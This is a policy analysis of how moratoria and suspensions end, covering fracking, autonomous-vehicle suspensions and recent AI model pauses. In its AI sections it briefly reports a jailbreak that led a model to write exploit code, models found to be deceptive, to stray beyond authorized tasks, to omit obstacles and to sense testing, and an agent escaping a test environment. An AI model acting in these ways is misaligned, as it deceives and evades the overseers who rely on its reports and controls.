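Maryland banned fracking, which extracts gas by pumping fluid underground at high pressure to crack the rock, six months before its moratorium would have ended. A 2015 law had stopped the state from issuing permits until October 1, 2017, and required its environment department to write rules in the meantime. The department proposed rules in 2016. In March 2017, Governor Larry Hogan, a Republican who had earlier supported fracking, endorsed a ban, and he signed it in April.

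The moratorium's fixed end date seems to have helped opponents of fracking. If the legislature had done nothing, the state could have begun issuing permits that October, so opponents had to act and could tell undecided legislators that there was no time left. Had the moratorium been indefinite, they might have settled for keeping it. The ban was also relatively easy to accept because Maryland had no producing shale gas wells to close.

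Unlike the whaling countries, Maryland's legislators openly decided to make the moratorium permanent, even though the department had completed its task. This shows that even a moratorium that passes the test can end in a ban.

### Do temporary pauses become permanent?

Industry groups often argue that they should treat any proposed pause as a ban, because temporary pauses tend to become permanent. Their reasoning is plausible, because during a long pause companies invest elsewhere and specialists change fields, leaving fewer people to press for its end. Other people come to depend on the pause, as Swiss farmers may if they sell their produce as free of genetic modification. Renewing a pause is also easier than starting one.

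Herzog and Parson note that some supporters of pauses also hope to turn them into bans later. While Italy's first moratorium was in force, the legislator Filippo Sensi said, "I will fight for the moratorium to become a ban" (Biometric Update's *Italy considers new biometric surveillance pilots amidst opposition's concerns*).

The best evidence for the argument is that reassuring research has repeatedly failed to end a pause. This happened with Swiss crops, whaling, and the dumping of radioactive waste at sea. Countries voluntarily suspended dumping in 1983 until experts had assessed the risks. The first assessment was inconclusive about low-level waste, so the countries extended the moratorium indefinitely and appointed a new panel. Over six years, that panel found no evidence of significant harm. The countries still banned dumping in 1993, with five abstentions and no votes against.

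Temporary moratoria do not generally become permanent. Recombinant DNA research resumed after about seven months, and NIH lifted the 2014 pause on virus research funding once it had a review process. California's limits on facial recognition and New York's moratorium on cryptocurrency mining both ended on their original dates with no new statewide rules. Pauses that last for decades are better known than those that expire.

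A moratorium seems most likely to become permanent when many people object to the activity for reasons that research cannot address, and when it hurts nobody with much influence. Both were true of Swiss crops. Europe had the same objections, but it also had companies and trading partners that wanted approvals badly enough to accept strict rules. In Italy, the ban Sensi hoped for failed because the police needed a law, while the shops and cinemas, which seem to have pressed much less, are still waiting.

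## Suspending one company: autonomous vehicles

A moratorium like Switzerland's can last for decades because nobody has to finish the work that would end it. This is less of a problem when a regulator suspends a single company, because the company has a strong incentive to fix what went wrong and ask to return. An operator suspension forbids one company to do something that remains legal for its competitors. It is usually based on an existing licence and by default lasts until the licensing authority is satisfied.

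To end an operator suspension, a regulator only has to decide whether one company is fit to return. It can do this without changing the rules for anyone else. General rules may follow if the case exposes a gap in the law, but nobody has promised to write them.

### Uber after the Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over when necessary, was watching a video on her phone, according to Fortune (2019). Uber stopped its road tests in every city within a day. Eight days after the crash, Governor Doug Ducey suspended the company's testing in Arizona without setting an end date. In May, with the suspension still in place, Uber closed its Arizona test program and cut about 300 jobs.

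Several other companies paused testing. Toyota stopped on American public roads because it worried about how the crash would affect its test drivers. The chipmaker Nvidia stopped to see what it could learn, and the startup nuTonomy stopped in Boston at the city's request. None of these pauses was tied to a new rule, and each ended when the company, or in nuTonomy's case the city, was ready. Google's sister company Waymo kept testing around Phoenix, in the state that had suspended Uber, and opened a commercial ride service there that December.

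Uber returned to public roads the same month, in Pittsburgh. It put two employees in each car, kept to 25 miles per hour, and drove only on weekdays in daylight on a short loop near its offices. This restored the two-person crews that, according to Fortune, Uber had cut to one person less than five months before the crash.

Pennsylvania's transportation department had authorized the return, but only under voluntary guidance it had issued that summer. The department had no clear legal power to keep Uber off the road while a licensed driver sat at the wheel. By the standard applied earlier to the recombinant DNA rules, Uber's conditions were guidance that it was free to relax.

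### What became of the investigators' recommendations

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It also blamed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

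The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have recognized her and begun braking more than four seconds before the collision. Arizona's suspension probably contributed little to that improvement, since Uber had left the state. The crash and the investigation are more likely causes.

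The NTSB made six recommendations. Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety nationally, and NHTSA (2020) responded to both the following March.

| Addressed to | Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing on public roads | Assessments stayed voluntary |
| NHTSA | Evaluate the assessments, including safeguards against inattentive operators | A voluntary program, proposed in January 2025 |
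| Arizona | Require an application with a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators | A 2021 law kept a system of self-certification |
| Arizona | Have experts review each application before granting a permit | Not part of the 2021 law |
| The association of state motor vehicle officials | Urge other states to do the same | Revised guidelines in 2020, which bind nobody |
| Uber | Finish building a safety management system | Uber sold its self-driving unit in January 2021 |

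Neither NHTSA nor Arizona appears to have turned the recommendations into requirements. The nearest equivalent is in California, which since 2026 has required companies to describe a "safety case", a structured argument that their vehicles are safe enough for the road. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* attributes the contents of the safety case to industry best practice. That makes it hard to credit the Tempe crash for the requirement, as does the eight-year gap between them.

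### Permits in California, a welcome in Arizona

In December 2016, before the crash, Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit, arguing that cars with an employee at the wheel did not need one. The California DMV revoked the registrations of the sixteen cars. Uber then moved its cars to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed the company.

California had required a permit for such testing since 2014, and companies had to train their test drivers. Arizona had no equivalent. An order that Ducey signed about two weeks before the crash required companies testing cars with nobody at the wheel to certify in writing that the cars met certain conditions, such as being able to stop safely if the system failed. Companies did not need the state's approval before testing.

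Arizona acted quickly despite its lighter regime. Ducey suspended Uber after eight days, while California took twenty-two days to suspend Cruise in 2023, partly because Cruise had left out important facts. Arizona mainly lacked a review before testing began and a defined process for resuming testing after a suspension. In California, Uber let its permit lapse at the end of March 2018, and the DMV told the company it would need a new one and would have to address the Arizona investigation in its application.

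The permit system also had a weakness in enforcement. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the department's existing powers allowed "only a complete cessation" of a company's operations. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reported that the DMV had halved the number of driverless cars Cruise could run in the city in August 2023, after a collision with a fire truck. The DMV could do this because Cruise agreed to its request. If Cruise had refused, the department would have had to accept the full fleet or stop all of it.

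### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (Silicon Republic, *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks*, 2023).

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said that the company showed video only up to the first stop and did not mention the dragging, which the department learned about from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video but had internet trouble. It also found that they had not pointed out the dragging, although more than 100 employees already knew about it.

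On October 24, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. The department found that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). The suspension had no set length, and the DMV gave Cruise a list of steps to complete before it would consider reinstating the permits. Cruise could still test in California with a safety driver.

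Two days later Cruise stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, although no other state had ordered it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company cut about a quarter of its staff in December.

Three authorities then imposed penalties:

- California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, fined Cruise $112,500.
- NHTSA obtained $1.5 million because the company's crash reports had left out the dragging.
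- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in a settlement in which Cruise admitted filing a false report.

All three penalties were for withholding information and together came to about $2.1 million, which was trivial for a business on which General Motors had spent more than $10 billion. Losing the driverless permits cost Cruise far more.

Cruise returned to the road in spring 2024 with human-driven cars in Phoenix. It then ran supervised tests there and in Texas, and in the fall it brought a few supervised cars back to two cities south of San Francisco. It never resumed driverless service. In December, General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The DMV therefore never decided whether Cruise was fit to operate without drivers again.

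The suspension surely hurt Cruise, which lost more than a year while Waymo expanded. Uber also gave up its self-driving unit after a suspension. But Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 without any suspension, because the technology was taking too long to make money. A suspension probably does the most damage to a company whose owner already doubts the investment.

### The rules that came later

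In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, and to report serious ones within a day. The order is binding, and both federal penalties against Cruise were based on its crash reports.

There is little evidence that Uber's suspension led to NHTSA's crash-reporting order. The order came three years later and required reports after crashes, whereas the NTSB had asked for safety assessments before testing. It also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot, whose crashes were a more pressing concern by then. The order is less secure than an ordinary regulation. California DMV's *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025) says NHTSA issued it under its general safety powers, and the department drafted its own reporting rules in case the federal government withdrew it. NHTSA kept the order but loosened it in June 2025, giving companies five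 days to report serious crashes.

In November 2022, Pennsylvania replaced its voluntary guidance with a law requiring companies to obtain a certificate from the transportation department, which can suspend or revoke it. The timing suggests that industry demand mattered more than the Uber case. State law had assumed that a licensed driver would sit behind the wheel, so companies needed a new law before they could remove the driver, and legislators could attach conditions to it. Supporters of the law included Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit. Virginia's local police had similarly needed a new law before they could use facial recognition.

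California has gone furthest. On April 28, 2026, it adopted what California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the most comprehensive such rules in the country. Some provisions applied immediately and others are taking effect in stages. The main ones are:

- Companies must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before applying to test without one, and for another 50,000 before applying for commercial deployment. For heavy vehicles, which California had previously banned from driving themselves, each figure is 500,000.
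- Emergency officials can close an area to driverless vehicles, and a company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes.
- The DMV can restrict part of a company's operations, for example by location, speed, weather or number of cars.
- Police can issue a notice to a company whose vehicle breaks a traffic law. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) dates this power from July 1 and adds that companies have 72 hours to respond.

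The evidence that Cruise's suspension led to these rules is strongest for the power to impose partial restrictions. The DMV justified this power by saying that it could previously only stop a company completely, and the Cruise case had recently shown why that was awkward. The rules also allow the department to demand information about an incident and to suspend a company that does not provide it, which looks like a response to the missing video. But this evidence is circumstantial, because the department's explanation of the restriction power does not mention Cruise.

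The DMV cited Cruise as a reason for making companies report stalled vehicles, but it referred to a federal investigation opened in December 2022, ten months before the suspension. The police notices and the emergency closures come from a 2024 statute by Phil Ting, the legislator who had sponsored California's facial recognition ban. San Francisco officials were complaining about driverless cars blocking fire engines well before October 2023. The heavy-vehicle rules have the least to do with Cruise, since they open California's roads to testing that other states already allowed.

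The DMV also softened its proposals after companies objected. It had planned to require monthly reports of every "disengagement" (each time a car left autonomous mode), but settled for reports of system failures that affect driving. It also dropped individual permits for the remote staff who advise the cars. The first change seems sensible, because counting disengagements makes a company with cautious test drivers look worse than one whose drivers wait too long to take over.

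### Stopping only the freeway rides

Within seven months, the DMV imposed a partial restriction on Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In April 2026 its cars failed to recognize closed roads several times, and an internal safety committee began reviewing the incidents on April 20, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. Freeway service continued for about a month. After further incidents on May 18, Waymo suspended it in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami (SFist, 2026), then recalled 3,871 vehicles to fix their software.

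Freeway rides resumed in late July. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. The DMV barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways starting November 11. The restriction lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

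The first pause evidently ended too early, because the software fix did not reliably solve the problem. This is a risk whenever cars return to traffic after a repair that the company could only partly test beforehand. SFist presented the pause as Waymo's own decision, but a DMV spokesperson later referred to "a prior restriction", so the department may have had some part in it.

Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to ask Waymo to reduce its operations voluntarily or stop all its driverless cars. Stopping them all would have been hard to justify when the known failures were on freeways and the company was providing more than half a million trips a week on other streets. A partial restriction is easier to impose, so a regulator can use it sooner. But it may also seem sufficient when the underlying fault is wider. A car that misreads cones and police on a freeway may also misread them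 on slower streets.

The order applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. It had been using freeways in five of its thirteen operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cruise had made the same choice in 2023. A company that runs the same software everywhere would struggle to explain why a fault is dangerous only in California, so a state suspension can affect operations well beyond the state's legal authority. It does not apply to competitors, which could continue using California's freeways if their permits allowed it.

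### A quiet return in Wuhan

In China, one company's failure led officials to hold up its competitors too. On the evening of March 31, 2026, a system fault stopped many of the robotaxis that the technology company Baidu runs in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go, some of them in the middle of the road. San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, put the number at about a hundred. Police reported no injuries. One passenger reached customer service through the emergency button within seconds, but another told reporters that the button's calls kept cutting off and that it took more than twenty phone calls to get an answer.

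Baidu's service stopped throughout the city the next day. The authorities also froze new robotaxi authorizations across the country, so the suspension of one operator became a moratorium on companies that had no part in the failure. San Vicente reported in July that authorizations were available again, and Momenta, another Chinese company, received a licence to test in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) describes the licence as part of a gradual resumption.

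Baidu itself had resumed service by August 3, when the Chinese news site ifeng reported that people could order its cars in three Wuhan districts. According to the trade site FintecDaily, the service covered only outlying areas with simpler traffic, and users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. Two days after the failure, a city transport official had promised that the results of the investigation would be made public. As of September 5, the company had still not disclosed the specific cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily.

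Officials may have examined the repairs carefully, and starting in the suburbs was a reasonable precaution. But without published findings, passengers cannot judge whether Baidu fixed the fault, and other companies cannot check their own systems for it. California has been only somewhat more open about Waymo. Its DMV has stated what the company must prove, but the freeway order was in force for six days before a newspaper made it public.

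## AI pauses that have already ended

Most AI pauses so far have worked like the suspensions of Uber and Cruise, in that one company stopped while its competitors carried on. They varied a good deal in what the company had to stop. A pause on AI can apply to:

- training, the computing run that produces a model
- internal use, in which the developer's own staff work with a finished model, for example to write code or help build the next one
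- public release, which gives customers access
- use in one country, while the model stays available elsewhere

Pausing the release, internal use or training of AI models usually doesn't stop the other two. A company that delays a release can keep using the model internally and can train its successor. The delay protects the public from customers who would misuse the model, but not from thieves who copy it or from anything the model does inside the company. A pause in training would keep developers from creating more dangerous models, but people could still misuse existing ones.

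No pause has yet stopped AI training across the industry, and there is no public sign that one has stopped it at any leading company.

### The six months that never began

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

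The pause was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. Very few companies would have had to stop. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute suggested limiting the computation used in a training run, which outsiders could at least have tried to measure.

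The termination condition was weaker. The letter set only a minimum, "at least" six months, and named nobody to decide whether the pause should continue after that. The institute hoped the companies would use the time to agree on how to proceed more safely. It also listed six other measures, including oversight of highly capable systems, but expected the whole program to take longer than six months. If the labs had agreed to pause, the six months would probably have ended before the rules were finished, much as New York's mining moratorium ended before its study was finished.

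When critics asked whether the pause had a precedent, the institute pointed to Asilomar. But the scientists who called for the 1974 pause worked in the field themselves, while most people who signed the 2023 letter had no training run to stop. The institute's staff wrote the letter with outside experts, and the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. How much AI development the pause covered, however, depended on the handful of companies able to train the models it targeted.

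The institute believed that those companies wanted a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another. If so, each needed assurance that the others had stopped, and no organization could provide it. The labs did not adopt the letter's terms and went on to train much stronger models. Since the pause never started, it offers no evidence about what happens when one expires.

### Italy and ChatGPT

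On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order that took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Ten days earlier, ChatGPT had leaked some users' conversations and subscribers' payment information. The Garante used existing privacy law. Article 58(2)(f) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a privacy regulator limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

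The order formally covered Italians' data, so it could have affected training that used it, but OpenAI could still train on other people's data. In practice, the order stopped use in Italy.

At first the limit was to last until ChatGPT complied with privacy law, as the Italian news agency reported in AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). That was a vague condition, because lawyers could argue for years about what compliance required. The regulator soon made it more exact. It met OpenAI's managers by video on April 5, and the company sent two letters offering changes and asking for an end to the restriction. The Garante privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then ordered nine measures, seven of them by April 30. In those seven, OpenAI had to:

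- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, and put it where people in Italy would see it before signing up
- let people object to the use of their data, whether or not they used ChatGPT
- correct false information about people, or erase their data if correction was technically impossible
- stop treating its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead
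- ask users in Italy for their age and turn away those who said they were minors

Once OpenAI had done these things, the limit was suspended automatically, without another vote by the regulator. The regulator could still step in again if the changes were inadequate. Unlike American virus researchers, OpenAI therefore did not have to wait for officials. ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the first order.

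The other two measures were due after the service returned. OpenAI had to submit a plan by May 31 for verifying users' ages instead of taking their word for it, and run an information campaign in the Italian media. By then the regulator no longer had the block as leverage, though it could still issue a fine or a new order.

In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over its handling of personal data in ChatGPT. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The block was probably more effective than the fine, since OpenAI offered concrete changes within about a week of losing its Italian users.

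### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

In June 2026, a single letter from American officials led to the withdrawal of two models worldwide. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement that has developed since a de facto licensing system, although Congress has not passed a licensing law.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and Lutnick threatened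 criminal and civil penalties.

The letter restricted who could use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order also extended to internal use, because it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not affect the company's other models or, apparently, its training.

Anthropic complied but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It said the evidence so far was verbal and concerned a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

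The government had some reason to be cautious. Officials had learned of a way around the safeguards within days of the release. They could not be sure what else it might make possible, and they could restore access later if the danger proved small. But Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no review by other agencies and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

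The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department can privately notify a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to foreigners from every country.

Using a chatbot may not even count as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as one, but a chatbot user receives only answers, not the model's code or the numerical parameters that make it work. The government could reply that a rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. According to the essay, this is probably not enough to make the answers an export. The rules don't treat showing a foreigner the version of a program that a computer runs as an export,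 even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling on the question.

### What changed before the models returned

Access to the two models returned in stages. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of named organizations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, citing "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

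The main technical change was small. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests, which blocks this technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

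Anthropic found that the technique had not given attackers anything new. Several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also reported that the government's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extremely strong. If that is right, the government had stopped a model whose original safeguards its own testers rated highly.

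The repair also does not fit the reason in Lutnick's letter very well. Officials had feared that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The classifier checks what users ask without checking who they are. Limiting Mythos 5 to named organizations addressed that fear more directly, but Fable 5 returned to users globally.

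Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* adds that the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

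None of this produced a published rule. Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak was serious enough to justify action, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a real attack
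- how easily someone can find it

This proposal would have been useful on June 12, because the Amazon finding would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests were sound. But it comes from companies that the result would affect, and no government has to follow it.

### A framework the public cannot read

The government completed a framework for testing new models that summer. President Trump had ordered it on June 2, ten days before Lutnick's letter, so it would have existed without the withdrawal of Fable and Mythos. His executive order expressly did not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The withdrawal may have influenced the framework's contents, but outsiders can't tell because the government has kept the text secret.

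Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that only participating companies would receive the details of the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the records include a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31.

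Officials cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws protect, and internal government communications. The third exemption fits poorly, because officials had gone over the framework with companies in August. Secrecy about test methods could be justified, since attackers might learn from them. It is harder to justify hiding which models the framework covers, one of the basic questions that Conner found still open in October.

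Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. The paper was written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that is highly critical of the president. Conner cites OpenAI's experience two weeks after the action against Anthropic. OpenAI had planned a full launch of GPT-5.6 on June 26, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

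OpenAI had no published test to pass in those twelve days, and no law required it to wait. Conner thinks the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat. OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best models, so it probably took the request to wait seriously, whatever the executive order said about licensing. It presented the delay as part of its continuing cooperation with the government, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news".

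### Holding back their own models

Anthropic had already held back a model on its own. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software before attackers had anything similar. Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them (*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, June 2026).

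Two months later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class that anyone could use. The company had spent the time on safeguards, moving staff from other teams to double the number of people working on them. It also had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers spend thousands of hours in total trying to break the safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

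It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes the same approach to biology, where the company started with a very broad filter and narrowed it after the release. The alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Filtering some requests resembles California's partial restriction on Waymo. The broad filter burdened users such as biologists with legitimate questions.

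Anthropic itself judged that Fable 5 was ready for release, with advice from outside testers. It described the safeguards at length, but neither of its June statements gives a score that the safeguards had to reach before release. Three days later, the government reached a different conclusion about the model. There was no shared standard that either side could show the other had misapplied.

In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

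OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the model scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its task. According to the accompanying safety report, as quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that month, the new model also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. That makes good scores somewhat less reassuring, because a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested.

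OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided that GPT-6.2 had passed. The shelving of GPT-6.1 is good evidence that the standard constrained the company, since it gave up a planned release over it. But OpenAI does not appear to have based either decision on a published pass mark, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI changed the standard.

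### Which endings the pauses fit

The table classifies each case by the five endings, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Case | What stopped | Who decided it could resume | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Nothing (it asked for a stop to training) | Nobody | None |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Use in one country | The regulator, by a published list | Binding rules for one company |
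| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Public release, and internal use by foreign staff | The Commerce Department | Binding rules for one company, mostly unpublished |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Full public release | OpenAI, with government approval | Quiet resumption |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Public release | Anthropic | Quiet resumption, with an extension for versions with fewer safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Public release | OpenAI | Quiet resumption, with a later model |

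Italy is the clearest case. OpenAI returned there under specific written orders, and a regulator could penalize it for ignoring them. The orders applied only to OpenAI, but other companies had reason to read them because the same privacy law covered them.

The June withdrawal is harder to classify. Anthropic's promises count as binding under the definition used here because Commerce can bring back the licence requirement if the company breaks them, and that requirement has already taken two models off the market. But the promises are weak as rules, because it is hard to prove that a company has broken a promise to work diligently on protocols, and a court might find that Commerce never had the authority to impose the requirement. The withdrawal created no new rule for any other developer.

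Both companies announced their releases, but the releases still count as quiet resumption. Each company's safeguards and tests applied only to its own work and were not standards for the field, so they don't count as guidance.

Anthropic's April hold ended only for the version with strong safeguards. The company released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners. After the government lifted its controls, Anthropic was still working with officials to decide which other partners could have access to it.

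OpenAI may never release GPT-6.1, but it had little need to once it had a better model. Because OpenAI kept training, shelving GPT-6.1 set the company back roughly a month. A pause on training would have delayed the better model too.

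## Whether the record supports a time-limited pause on frontier AI

OpenAI says it has stopped training as well as releases. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost" after an AI agent escaped from a sealed-off test environment in September 2026. The pause did not bind other developers, and OpenAI now argues that the industry needs shared rules so that careful companies do not fall behind.

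A time-limited pause on the whole industry is one way to make room for such rules. Its supporters can draw an argument from earlier pauses, which has four premises:

1. Pauses ended in binding rules more often when the activity stayed forbidden by default, a named body had to write the rules, and coverage was wide.
2. These features helped to cause the rules.
3. Frontier AI is similar enough to the earlier technologies for the same features to work.
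4. Somebody has the authority to impose such a pause and to end it.

The record gives some support to the claims about the default and the named body, but very little to the claim about coverage. The most serious difference between AI and the older cases is that nobody has agreed on a test for resuming. In the United States, a pause on training would probably also need a new law.

### Which pauses produced binding rules

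The table covers sixteen well-documented pauses. "Default" is what would happen if nobody acted. A "rule-writer" is a body that had to produce rules or a decision and was able to. Coverage is "wide" if the pause applied to most of those able to carry on the activity.

| Pause | Default | Rule-writer | Coverage | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Stopped | Yes | Wide | Binding rules, through funding |
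| Fetal research, 1974 | Stopped | Yes | Partial | Binding rules, through funding |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge, 1976 | Allowed | Yes | Wide | Binding rules |
| IVF research, 1980 | Stopped | In name only | Partial | Funding stayed blocked |
| Whaling, 1986 | Stopped | Yes | Wide | Still in force |
| EU modified crops, 1999 | Stopped | Yes | Wide | Binding rules |
| Swiss modified crops, 2005 | Allowed | Only at times | Wide | Extended five times |
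| Bird flu research, 2012 | Stopped | No | Wide | Mostly quiet resumption |
| Virus research funding, 2014 | Stopped | Yes | Partial | Binding rules, through funding |
| Fracking in Maryland, 2015 | Allowed | Yes | Wide | Permanent ban |
| Police body cameras in California, 2020 | Allowed | No | Wide | Quiet resumption |
| Amazon's sales to police, 2020 | Allowed | No | Partial | Extended indefinitely |
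| New York schools, 2020 | Stopped | Yes | Wide | Permanent ban on facial recognition |
| Virginia's local police, 2021 | Stopped | No | Wide | Binding rules, then the ban again |
| Private cameras in Italy, 2021 | Allowed | No | Partial | Extended twice |
| New York cryptocurrency mining, 2022 | Allowed | Study only | Partial | Quiet resumption |

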